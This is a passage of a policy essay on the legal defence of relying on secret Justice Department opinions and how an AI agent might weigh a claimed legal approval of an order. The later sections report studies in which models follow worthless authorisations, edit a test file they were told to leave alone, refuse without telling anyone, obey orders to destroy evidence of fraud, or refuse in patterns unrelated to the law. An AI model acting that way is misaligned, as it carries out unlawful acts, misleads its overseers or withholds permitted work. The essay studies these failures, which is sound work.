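Only someone who broke the law needs the defence of reliance on an official statement. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, describes that statement as one "afterward determined to be invalid or erroneous". An officer who cited this to prove that the files were lawful would be using a defence meant for unlawful conduct.

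Judges may never apply the test to an OLC opinion, because of what Goldsmith calls comity between administrations. The Justice Department both gives the advice and brings federal prosecutions. If a new attorney general prosecuted people who had relied on an earlier opinion, officials would stop trusting OLC's opinions, including the sound ones, and might stop asking for them. Even an attorney general who thinks an opinion was terrible therefore has a reason not to prosecute people who relied on it. Pines considered such a prosecution "virtually unfathomable".

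Goldsmith is less sure that this restraint will survive the present administration, whose attitude to legal norms he calls radical. But the president can also pardon people before anyone charges them. Joe Biden did so in 2025, and Goldsmith expects Donald Trump to issue hundreds and possibly thousands of these pardons near the end of his term. A pardon does not make the conduct lawful either, and it covers only federal crimes. Pines points to a separate immunity from state charges for federal officers who do only what is necessary and proper to carry out an act that federal law authorises.

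### The interrogators and the prosecutor

The interrogation programme tested whether relying on legal opinions would still protect officials under an attorney general, Eric Holder, who disliked those opinions. Before taking office, he had called the programme "excessive and unlawful", and at his confirmation hearing he agreed that waterboarding was unlawful.

On August 24, 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder asked John Durham, a career prosecutor, to review whether interrogators had broken the law. But the Department of Justice's *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder Regarding a Preliminary Review* (2009) ruled out prosecuting anyone who had acted "in good faith and within the scope" of guidance from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The International Commission of Jurists (2009) welcomed the review but said it was "deeply concerned" about this limit. Because of the limit, Durham looked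 mainly at techniques OLC had not approved.

Durham examined possible CIA involvement in the interrogation of 101 detainees and recommended full criminal investigations into two deaths in custody, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of the Attorney General Regarding Investigation into the Interrogation* (2011). A year later the department closed both cases without charges because it lacked the admissible evidence to convict anyone. The department's *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder on Closure of Investigation* added that the inquiry did not resolve "broader questions regarding the propriety of the examined conduct".

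Holder's decision is good evidence that comity works, but it doesn't show whether a judge would have accepted the interrogators' defence, because no judge had to rule on it.

### Holes in the shield

Someone who goes beyond what OLC approved loses the protection, at least in theory. Someone whose agency gave OLC the wrong facts might lose it too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Thoughts on the Legal Barriers to a Torture Prosecution* points out that the interrogation memos assumed facts, such as the effects of the techniques, that may have been inaccurate. The CIA's interrogators did not follow the description of waterboarding that OLC had approved, so the opinion may not have covered some of them.

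Pines found that because torture is a crime of specific intent, an interrogator who stayed below the memorandum's organ-failure threshold could defend himself by saying he never intended torture. An interrogator who went past the threshold, trusting the argument that a wartime president could override the statute, could not use this defense, because the same memorandum classified his conduct as torture.

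Collusion may also limit the defence. In the 2024 Supreme Court case on Trump's immunity from prosecution, the government's lawyer, Michael Dreeben, suggested that estoppel might not protect people whose collusion over the advice was itself a crime, though he did not see this as a realistic possibility. Turley (2008), a law professor, thought some Bush officials had come close to this by seeking opinions from John Yoo to create the defence. The boat-strike memo, with its reported assurance about prosecution, raises the same suspicion, because The Intercept reports that OLC wrote it as senior military and civilian lawyers were raising more and more questions. But an agency with real doubts ought to ask for advice, and wanting protection is not bad faith. Whether the lawyers could have said no matters more than whether the agency wanted protection.

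The main academic dispute is over the word "reasonable". Marty Lederman called waterboarding "patently illegal", but thought almost no court would find a CIA officer's reliance on OLC advice unreasonable enough to justify a prosecution. The law professor Kevin Heller replied in *Why I Disagree with Marty Lederman About Prosecuting Waterboarders* (Opinio Juris, 2008). He argued that if relying on advice from the right office is always reasonable, the requirement of reasonableness means nothing. He also noted that international criminal law does not recognise this defence, since otherwise a state could excuse its own war crimes in advance.

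Heller's *Obama Releases Memos; Promises Impunity; Misunderstands Estoppel by Entrapment* (Opinio Juris, 2009) pointed out that President Obama's promise not to prosecute required good faith but not reasonable reliance. Holder's press release that day included the word "reasonably", but his August statement dropped it. Heller also asked how anyone could rely on an opinion whose author could not confidently predict that a court would agree with him. Pines had already argued that such hedging should not matter, because an official has no higher-ranking lawyer to ask.

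Wendel, a legal ethics scholar, thinks a Navy lieutenant flying a helicopter cannot assess OLC's legal work, so he can reasonably rely on an opinion because OLC issued it, whatever its quality. The exception is when something in the situation would lead a person who sincerely wanted to obey the law to ask more questions. This argument is persuasive when legality depends on a technical point, such as what counts as an armed conflict. It is less persuasive when applied to the CIA's interrogators, whom the White House described as professionals with an average age of 40 and hundreds of hours of training, and who could see what they were doing to the prisoner.

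Pines would rather hold the government responsible than the employee who followed its advice. That seems fair to the employee, but his own account shows that it might offer a victim little. The statute that lets people sue the government for its employees' wrongs excludes claims that arise abroad, and the state secrets privilege can end other claims. A man tortured in a secret prison overseas because of a bad opinion might have nobody to sue.

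### The defence in the Detainee Treatment Act

Congress wrote a narrower defence in the *Detainee Treatment Act of 2005*. As the Congressional Research Service (2008) explains, Senator John McCain's amendments prohibiting cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees became law together with protections for the people who interrogate them. The defence covers officials who took part in detaining or interrogating foreigners whom the government believed to be dangerous terrorists. It applies only if the government had authorised the practice and determined at the time that it was lawful. The official must also not have known that the practice was unlawful, and it must be one that "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known was unlawful.

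Congress made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice "an important factor, among others" in deciding what such a person would have known. This is closer to Heller's view than to Wendel's, because a jury could accept that OLC approved a practice and still find that such a person would have known it was unlawful. Congress also stated that the section grants no immunity from prosecution.

The act does not replace the golden shield, since it leaves every other defence available, and an official could still plead estoppel. In 2006 Congress extended the act back to September 11, 2001, for some war-crimes prosecutions. It covers only detention and interrogation, so it would not help anyone who took part in the boat strikes or compiled files on citizens.

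### The soldier who has not read the opinion

Military law uses the "ordinary sense" standard. Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon took part in killing hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, said he had been following orders. A military appeals court upheld his murder conviction in 1973, applying the test of whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that such an order was unlawful. Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones. The Navy's handbook for commanders, which Goldsmith quotes, gives the murder of a civilian as an example of a "patently illegal" order.

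An OLC opinion that a soldier has never heard of can't make his order any less manifestly unlawful, because it doesn't change what he or anyone in his place would know. If his commander tells him that OLC approved the operation, that is relevant, and an ordinary person would give it some weight. But the soldier still doesn't know OLC's reasoning, so he is trusting the office's reputation and his commander's word.

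In a doubtful case, a secret opinion may be enough to justify obeying an order. A pilot can't work out from the cockpit whether the United States is at war with a cartel, and OLC's approval could reasonably persuade him to obey. But anyone can recognise an order to kill survivors in the water as criminal without asking a lawyer, and the duty to refuse exists for such orders. If a commander could make one binding by mentioning a memo, the government could remove the duty whenever it found a cooperative lawyer.

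The government's public position leaves out this distinction. Wendel quotes a Justice Department spokesman who said that the boat strikes complied with the laws of war, that the orders were therefore lawful, and that troops who follow lawful orders are not subject to prosecution. The troops have to take the first claim on trust, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Senator Adam Schiff, who has read the memo, said he "would certainly not want to rely on the rationale". A pilot who heard that might feel obliged to inquire further, and the person to ask would be his unit's lawyer. In Just Security, a group of former military lawyers used only public facts to set out the advice such a lawyer should have given before the first strike.

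This pilot might also have trouble claiming estoppel. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, he would have to prove that an authorised official told him the strikes were permissible, and he may have only a commander's summary of a memo addressed to somebody else. Wendel still expects the memo to protect the pilot from prosecution.

### What an AI agent should try to get right

A human official has reason to want this legal protection because they could go to prison. An AI agent can't, so an offer of immunity gives it nothing. The defence in the Detainee Treatment Act wouldn't apply to it anyway, since it covers only an agent who is "a United States person". A developer who trained an AI to proceed whenever OLC has approved would be copying a habit that makes sense mainly for people who can be imprisoned.

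The lack of fear also has a drawback. Schiff's remark suggests that some officials might refuse a doubtful order because they aren't sure the opinion will protect them, and an AI would not refuse for that reason. An AI henchman would consider its principal's legal risk instead. Since a bad opinion protects the principal almost as well as a good one, the henchman would go ahead as soon as OLC had signed any opinion.

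A law-following agent needs some other standard. It could predict what a court would hold, adopt the executive's official position, or look for the best reading of the law. In routine work, all three nearly always lead to the same answer.

The official position, a prediction of what a court would hold, and the best reading of the law can give different answers. Suppose the CIA had asked an AI agent in June 2005 to plan a waterboarding session. The official position was that waterboarding was lawful, since Steven Bradbury had approved it for OLC the month before. It was much less certain that a court would agree, as Bradbury had admitted about the ban on cruel treatment. Lederman and Heller both thought the law plainly prohibited waterboarding, and Heller pointed out that the United States had prosecuted people for it. An agent that followed the official position would have planned the session,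 while one that looked for the best reading would have had good grounds to refuse.

An agent that adopts the official position can cite *Smith v. Jackson*, and it does not set a machine's legal judgment above the attorney general's. But the executive could then lift any restraint on the agent by writing a memo. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest predicting how courts would rule, which avoids this problem if the agent asks what judges would hold after hearing the whole case. In 2005, a judge would probably have dismissed a case about waterboarding under the state secrets privilege, without deciding whether it was lawful. An agent that predicted only that outcome would have been treating the privilege as permission to waterboard.

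An agent that looks for the best reading of the law can reach an answer even where no court has ruled. But it may misread the law and obstruct a lawful operation, perhaps because it lacks a fact that OLC had. A developer could reduce that risk by giving the agent the same threshold as a soldier, so that it refuses outright only when an action is plainly illegal and otherwise raises its doubts with a human.

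The choice of standard also determines how much of a secret opinion the agent needs. To follow the official position, it would need only a reliable report of OLC's conclusion. To predict a court's ruling or find the best reading, it would also benefit from OLC's reasoning and the facts OLC assumed, because it could not judge from the conclusion alone whether OLC was right.

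## How could an AI weigh an opinion that it cannot read?

An AI agent that is told a classified opinion approves an order should become less confident that the order is illegal, even if it can't read the opinion, because government lawyers presumably approve lawful requests more often than unlawful ones. How much its confidence should fall depends on how often the lawyers approve requests they should have rejected, and how often officials claim an approval they don't have. Nobody outside the government knows either rate, so the numbers in the example below are illustrative.

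### When a claim of approval should change the decision

Suppose that after reading the published law, the agent estimates a probability p of 0.4 that compiling the two hundred files would be unlawful. Suppose also that carrying out an unlawful order is four times as bad as refusing a lawful one. If a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 1, complying has an expected loss of 4p and refusing has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 0.2, so the agent should comply when p is below 0.2 and refuse when it is above 0.2, as it is here.

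The officer now says that OLC has approved the order. Suppose that of 1,000 orders that look like this one to the agent, 400 are unlawful and 600 are lawful. A careful office might approve 95 percent of the lawful orders, or 570, and 20 percent of the unlawful ones, or 80. Of the 650 approved orders, 80 are unlawful, or about 12 percent. That is below the threshold, so the agent should now comply.

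This calculation assumes that officers tell the truth when they say the office approved an order. The office rejected the other 350 orders, of which 320 were unlawful. If officers falsely claim approval for 30 percent of the rejected orders, the agent hears 105 more claims, 96 of them for unlawful orders. Unlawful orders then make up 176 of the 755 claims, or 23 percent, so the agent should refuse after all. With this office, the agent should stop relying on claims of approval once officers lie about more than one rejection in five.

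Honest officers don't help much if the office itself is lenient. Suppose an office approved 80 percent of lawful orders and 60 percent of unlawful ones. Given 600 lawful orders and 400 unlawful ones, it would approve 480 of the lawful orders and 240 of the unlawful ones. A third of its approvals would be for unlawful orders, so the agent should refuse.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. Let *a* be the share of lawful orders that the office approves, *b* the share of unlawful orders that it approves, and *f* the share of rejected orders for which officers claim approval anyway. Then:

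probability that the order is unlawful, given a claim = pU / (pU + (1 − p)L)

where U = b + f(1 − b) is the chance of hearing a claim when the order is unlawful, and L = a + f(1 − a) is the chance when it is lawful. An agent whose public law reading was much more confident, with p at 0.9, would get these results:

| | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful office, honest officers | 0.12 | 0.65 |
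| Careful office, false claims for 30% of rejections | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Lenient office, honest officers | 0.33 | 0.87 |

None of these claims lowers the probability from 0.9 to close to 0.2. An approval would be enough only if the careful office approved fewer than 3 percent of unlawful orders and the officers were honest.

A claim can therefore change the decision only within a limited range. The agent complies with orders that start below 0.2 anyway. With the careful office and honest officers, an approval is enough for orders that start as high as 0.54. With the lenient office, the limit is 0.25, so its approvals rarely change the decision. The outcome depends heavily on whether the agent, reading public law, puts an order at 0.3 or at 0.9, and on whether it would give the same answer twice.

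### How well models read published law

Models have improved quickly on ordinary legal questions. O'Keefe and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. Models can also be more consistent than judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model responded to precedent but not to sympathy, which had swayed the judges somewhat. In another experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture, judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges were inconsistent and made some errors, while the models made none, according to the University of Chicago Law School's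 *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

Posner doesn't think this makes models good judges. He points out that they learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have little information about the pressures behind real decisions. This is especially limiting with secret law, because the agent has to estimate how a government office behaves when it doesn't expect to publish its reasoning.

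Results are weaker on hard questions, where p is most likely to fall in the range that matters. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, summarised the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked three models who should win. They asked each question 20 times in identical words, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5's answer changed at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4 percent. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them; they differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

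Those models are now two years old, and newer ones may well be steadier, but that wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. Claude 3.5, the steadiest of the three, agreed with the court on 53 percent of the questions, barely better than chance. The score is low partly because the study used only cases on which experienced judges had disagreed. An agent that got the same answer 20 times on such a question shouldn't conclude that p is close to 0 or 1.

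The wording of a question can also affect a model's legal judgment. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, phrasing each question in nine ways, such as asking whether the policy covered the loss or whether it didn't. Slight changes in format could reverse a model's conclusion, and at best the models' answers correlated moderately with those of 1,338 people who had judged the same disputes. The researchers took each model's answer from the first word of its response, so the models couldn't reason beforehand, and 14 of the 15 were open-weight. An agent with time to reason might do better. But the officer usually chooses the words of the order, and a developer wouldn't want the agent's view of the law to depend on them.

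Some of the disagreement comes from differences in interpretive method. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. On the five most contested rules, telling all the models to use the same interpretive method, such as reading the rule narrowly, generally reduced the disagreement. The word "relevant" in Section 215 would have posed the same problem. An agent told to read statutes narrowly would probably have assigned a high probability p that the bulk collection of telephone records was unlawful, and one told to read them broadly a lower p. The developer would be choosing between these methods, perhaps without noticing.

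### Guessing at a missing text

An agent in this position also has to recognise that the relevant document is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a similar ability with passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose what that case had decided from five candidates. Demir added the option "none of these" to every passage and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case. When the right answer was missing, the six text-generating models still chose a wrong one 38 to 86 percent of the time.

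Most of those models were small and cheap, and all of them ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest agents probably do better. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong answer on 30 percent of the passages with no right one, but it also abstained on 26 percent of the passages where the right answer was available. No text-generating model abstained on more than 8 percent of those passages. The trade-off is the same as in the worked example, where a lower threshold prevents some unlawful acts but causes more wrongful refusals. Wrong citations halved when Demir accepted the best text-generating model's answer only if a decision model agreed.

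The agent might be able to infer what the hidden opinion contains, since language models are surprisingly good at a similar task. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time and models 88 percent. The researchers estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60 percent.

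A secret opinion matters most to the agent when it departs from the natural reading of the statute, because otherwise the agent has already reached the same conclusion. In that case, the agent has to predict an argument that the published law gives little reason to expect. Hardly anyone reading the torture statute in 2002 would have guessed that OLC had taken its definition of severe pain from laws on health benefits. An agent might do better at predicting the conclusion, because it can guess what the officials wanted. But if it can predict the approval from the officials' wishes alone, the approval is weak evidence that the order is lawful.

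### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the office's approval gives the agent new information. It does if the lawyers know facts that the agent doesn't, such as that a judge has already authorised the files. If they had only the same statutes to read and their client wanted them to approve, their approval should count for less. The formula also treats all approvals alike, even one as hesitant as Steven Bradbury's in 2005.

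The approval rates are also guesses. They can't be estimated from the disclosed opinions, because the worst opinions are more likely to become public. The rate of false claims won't stay fixed either. If officers learn that mentioning an approval makes the agent comply, more of them will mention one. In the example, the agent should disregard these claims once officers make them for over a fifth of rejected orders. A developer who measured the rate before deploying the agent would probably underestimate it.

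The four-to-one ratio is also a simplification, because officials can't undo a killing the way they can delete a file compiled by mistake. If a wrongful killing were 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the agent would have to refuse any order with more than a 1 percent chance of being unlawful. An order that started at 10 percent would still be at 2 percent after the careful office approved it, so the agent should refuse it. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon that refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the allied soldiers depending on it.

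An agent that relies on a single p also assumes that the law has one correct answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) questions that assumption in its discussion of judges who ask chatbots what a legal term means. In some disputes, there may be no single correct answer until a court or legislature settles the question. An agent that reported a 40 percent chance of illegality would then be describing a disagreement among reasonable readers as if it were uncertainty about a fact. It might do better to tell the officer what the disagreement is about.

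The formula's most serious omission is scale. It describes one agent facing one order, but a government might run thousands of copies of the same model. If an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten clerks, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of recognising the problem and refusing, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one refuses. With ten copies of one model that all reason alike, the chance is only 30 percent. Random differences between runs would restore some independence, which helps when the order needs every copy to cooperate, but not when any one copy can do the job, because a single run that complies is then enough.

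Switching between models from different companies might not help much. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the grading rules left a point to judgment, the examiners split between two coherent readings. The models overwhelmingly chose the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority one, whatever their size, price or maker. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three model judges assessing work on European Court of Human Rights cases were consistent with one another but correlated only weakly with human annotators. The humans hardly agreed among themselves on one of the main scores, so that result doesn't prove the models wrong. But the two studies suggest that models share reading habits, and an office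 that knew those habits could write opinions to suit them.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects a similar effect across the law, with doctrine becoming more centralised and brittle as AI agents take over legal work. Under secrecy, a shared mistake would also last longer. When human officials misread a rule, a colleague may eventually object, as Goldsmith and Philbin did over the surveillance programme. If the officials were replaced by copies of one model that had all accepted the original approval, none of them would object.

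### What models do when someone claims authority

In recent experiments, some models gave claims of authority far more weight than they deserved. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation, and the suppliers that met it cost nearly twice as much as those that didn't. In some runs, the instructions also said that a manager had authorised staff to disregard such rules. The researchers tested each model with this authorisation at four levels of enforcement. In 15 of the 48 combinations of model and enforcement level, the model never chose a compliant supplier.

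A manager cannot waive a state regulation, so the assistant should have disregarded the authorisation. But the test was harder than it sounds, because in these runs the instructions only stated that the regulation existed and didn't tell the assistant to obey it. Most of the 12 models were open-weight, the kind a company might adapt for itself. A standing instruction to follow all applicable law whatever employees asked raised every model's compliance under pressure from employees, by between 7 and 76 percentage points. In 96 percent of violations in the study, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasons, so an overseer who read those reasons would usually have seen that the model knew about it.

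Newer and stronger models were much harder to persuade. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three of these models software repairs that they couldn't fully complete without editing a test file they had been told not to touch. In some runs, a message falsely claimed that someone had authorised the change. Claude Fable 5.1 didn't change the file in any of 20 such runs. GPT-5.6 Sol changed it in 2 of 18, and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed it in 1 of 14 but undid the change on its next turn. These samples are small, and a software test is very different from a surveillance order.

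Zhang also found that the developer's wording affected whether Fable reported the conflict. Under the stricter of two sets of instructions, Fable reported it to a human in all 13 runs with a false authorisation. In all seven runs under the other set, it left the file alone but reported nothing. If a government's AI agent refuses silently, a supervisor or lawyer has no chance to correct either the officer or the agent.

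Neither experiment measures whether a model can give a claim the right weight. The authorisation was worthless in both, so a model that ignored every such claim would have scored perfectly. In the worked example, where most claims are true, an agent that did the same would refuse hundreds of lawful orders.

Some models have failed at much easier cases. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested models ten times each on a scenario in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violent crime. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok 4 refused half the time. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and two Claude Sonnet models refused every time. No hidden opinion could have made this order look lawful, so a model that obeyed it would be unlikely to refuse an order that came with a claim of legal approval.

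A model that refuses more often doesn't necessarily understand the law better. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and compared how often they refused with how well they followed the law of war when they took part. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on legal compliance. No model refused any scenario set in the post-Soviet region, although those scenarios were as violent as the others. An agent that refuses because an order resembles something in its safety training may refuse lawful orders and carry out unlawful ones.

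### Four rules for the agent

A developer could train the agent to follow a fixed rule instead of weighing each claim. The table compares four such rules on the 1,000 orders from the example. It assumes that p is 0.4, that the office is the careful one, and that officers falsely claim approval for 30 percent of rejected orders. Each unlawful act counts as a loss of 4 and each wrongful refusal as a loss of 1.

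| Rule | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the public law reading | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Defer to any claimed opinion | 176 | 21 | 725 |
| Refuse only manifestly unlawful orders | 400 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Wait for the opinion or a verified summary | 80 | 30 | 350, plus the cost of delay |

**Following the public law reading** means ignoring the claim. The rule works best when the office will approve almost anything, as with waterboarding in 2005, when the published statute was a better guide than the official position. It also gives officers no reason to lie about approval, since the agent ignores what they say about it. It fails badly when the answer depends on something outside the published statutes, as with the Section 702 collection that continues under a court ruling. The rule can also make the agent too permissive, because a secret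 ruling such as Judge Bates's in 2011 may forbid what the published law seems to allow.

**Deferring to any claimed opinion** suits an agency with careful lawyers and honest staff. If no officer lied, the policy's total loss in the example would fall from 725 to 350, and no operation would have to wait. But anyone could get an order carried out by claiming that an opinion supports it. This would have worked for Oliver North, whose legal approval was a cursory analysis in his safe. The policy does the most damage where the law is clearest. If p were 0.9 for all 1,000 orders, the agent would carry out 396 unlawful ones.

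**Refusing only manifestly unlawful orders** holds the agent to the same standard as a soldier. This rule can stop the worst acts, such as killing shipwrecked survivors, without requiring access to secrets or much legal skill, and it rarely obstructs legitimate work. It does badly in the table because an order with a 40 percent chance of being unlawful isn't manifestly unlawful, so the agent carries out all 1,000. The rule fails worst when illegal acts look like routine office work. Judges disagreed for years about the telephone records, so no single request for them would have seemed plainly criminal, and an agent following this rule could have processed millions of them.

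The soldier's standard may not suit a machine. The law excuses a soldier who obeys a doubtful order partly because he may have no legal training and no time to research it. An agent that can read the statute and the case law in a minute has less of an excuse. But its reading may be unstable, or may contain a mistake that every other copy also makes.

**Waiting for the opinion or a verified summary** ranks best in the table because it removes the false claims. The remaining errors are the office's own, the 80 unlawful orders that it really did approve. But 570 lawful orders must wait for confirmation. The rule still beats following the public law reading as long as the average delay does less than about 44 percent of the harm of an outright refusal. The order for the two hundred files is close to the best case, since the investigation would probably lose little if the agent waited a day while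 someone other than the officer confirmed the approval.

The worst case is an emergency, such as a hostage rescue, in which an hour's delay is as bad as a refusal. There may also be no document to produce, because OLC gave its advice by phone or hasn't yet written it down, as on the day of the first boat strike. If the approval exists only in a compartment that nobody may discuss with the agent or its overseers, the agent never gets confirmation, so the rule makes it refuse permanently. Officials might then give the job to a system that requires less confirmation.

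Verification also doesn't help much when the published law is clear. If p, the probability that the order is unlawful, starts at 0.9, a confirmed approval from the careful office lowers it only to 0.65. Over 1,000 such orders, an agent that obeyed every confirmed approval would incur a total loss of 725, compared with 100 for an agent that refused them all.

A developer could therefore combine the rules so that the agent asks for verification only where it might change the decision. In the example, the agent would comply below 0.2, refuse above 0.54 whatever the office had said, and wait for confirmation in between. The upper limit depends on how careful the office is. If the developer assumed the lenient office, the agent would wait only between 0.2 and 0.25, and would refuse the order for the files even if the approval were confirmed.

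## Would it help to let the AI read the opinion?

The agent would have to guess much less if the government showed it the opinion. This is now practical because commercial AI models run on networks that hold classified documents.

### Models on classified networks

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it worked inside Maven, the Palantir system the military uses for intelligence and command. Talks over the terms of use broke down early in 2026. In late February OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

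On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven firms, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, and added Oracle a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the agreements cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon gave no dates, and DefenseScoop could not establish which firms already had permission to run their models on these networks (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

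The Pentagon's technology chief told reporters that by September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that Maven's users were trying ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said the department would spread frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks "and into [Special Access Programs] as well" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). These programmes are the Pentagon's version of compartments, so his plan would put models close to the kind of document the officer is citing.

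None of these statements mentions legal opinions. The agent in the example may also be more advanced than what many offices have. One official told Vincent that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, or connect it to their inbox.

### Getting access

Running on a top-secret network does not give a model permission to read everything on it. Human officials must be granted access to each programme separately, and even the NSA's own lawyers were refused the opinion on warrantless surveillance. The equivalent for an AI agent would be permission to open one file for one task.

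If a developer trained a model on the opinion, anyone who used that model might be able to extract the text. Supplying the text only for the length of a task is safer, as long as the records of the task stay in the opinion's compartment. But the agent could still reveal the opinion through its answers. An officer without access to the opinion could ask for files on citizens, then on foreigners, then for a month instead of a year, and work out the opinion's limits from which requests the agent accepted. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), defence researcher Josh Wallin raised a related worry about declassification, that an adversary can assemble a secret from pieces that look harmless separately.

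Some of the secrecy that keeps an AI agent from reading legal opinions may be unnecessary. The Air Force has complained of frequent over-classification and high error rates among the hundreds of officials who make the original classification decisions. The pilot program that Lawrence describes will use AI tools to help with these decisions, and could make more legal analysis available. It could also repeat a mistaken classification much faster than people do.

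In the boat-strike case, giving an AI access to the memo might also weaken the government's claim to privilege, as showing it to people who carry out the strikes can. Judge Engelmayer had no reason to consider whether an AI agent counts as a reader, but government lawyers would probably think about it before giving one the memo.

### Is it the real opinion?

An agent with access to the opinion still has to know that the text is genuine, complete and current. Either the CIA's general counsel or the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) got this wrong about a document on interrogation.

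In the spring of 2003, lawyers from the CIA and OLC worked on three unsigned, undated pages of bullet points entitled "Legal Principles". The bullet points extended OLC's 2002 advice on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, to al-Qaeda captives in general, and concluded that the CIA's techniques violated no federal statute "or other law". A year later, the CIA asked OLC to reaffirm them. Jack Goldsmith, by then the head of OLC, replied in a letter of June 10 that the bullet points had never been an OLC opinion or stated the office's views (Goldsmith 2004).

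Scott Muller, the CIA's general counsel, objected four days later. In his letter (CIA, 2004), he recalled that John Yoo and other OLC staff had drafted much of the document, and that a slide based on it had been shown to the vice president and the attorney general. He asked what the document was for if the CIA could not rely on it, and how much weight his lawyers should give to oral or unsigned advice. In a memo to the CIA's inspector general, Goldsmith (2004) maintained that OLC had made the document's status clear in June 2003 and had never fully analysed some of the positions in it.

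An AI agent that found those pages in the CIA's files in late 2003 would have had good reason to treat them as OLC's view, since the agency's top lawyer did. A signature would have helped, and a register of current opinions even more. But OLC keeps no single list of its most highly classified opinions. The Pentagon wants its new classification system to become the one authoritative record of original classification decisions, so a similar register for legal opinions seems technically feasible.

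A genuine opinion can also be incomplete. POGO noticed that one of the opinions OLC published in 2018 cites an earlier opinion whose title OLC still blacks out on its official lists. An agent allowed to read one memorandum might find that the main step in its reasoning relies on another memorandum that the agent can't open.

### Written for one client

OLC writes its opinions for officials who usually want to do something, and nobody has the job of arguing that they can't. In his June 10 letter, Goldsmith described a practice, dating back at least to 1924, of requiring an agency to submit its own legal views before it gets a written opinion. He thought this made the process more complete, and it does, but the file then contains the agency's argument and no opposing one.

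The client may also supply the facts. The CIA gave OLC a psychological profile of Abu Zubaydah and assured it that the techniques would do him no lasting mental harm. Part of the evidence came from a military course that trained American personnel to resist interrogation and had used waterboarding on some students. The CIA's medical office later complained that nobody had consulted it, according to the CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004). The doctors considered the training so different from what the interrogators did that it was almost irrelevant.

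An agent that knows the public law could notice some omissions. It would have seen at once that Yoo's surveillance opinion left out *Youngstown*. But it could not have inferred from the text of the interrogation opinion that the CIA's doctors disagreed with the evidence.

### Four questions to ask of an opinion

A developer could have the agent put the same questions to every opinion it reads:

- Did the lawyers answer the strongest authority against them?
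- Is the opinion still in force?
- Are the facts they assumed true?
- Does the order fall within what they approved?

Suppose the CIA had asked an AI agent in March 2003 to plan more waterboarding of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the accused planner of the September 11 attacks, and had given it the classified opinion of August 2002.

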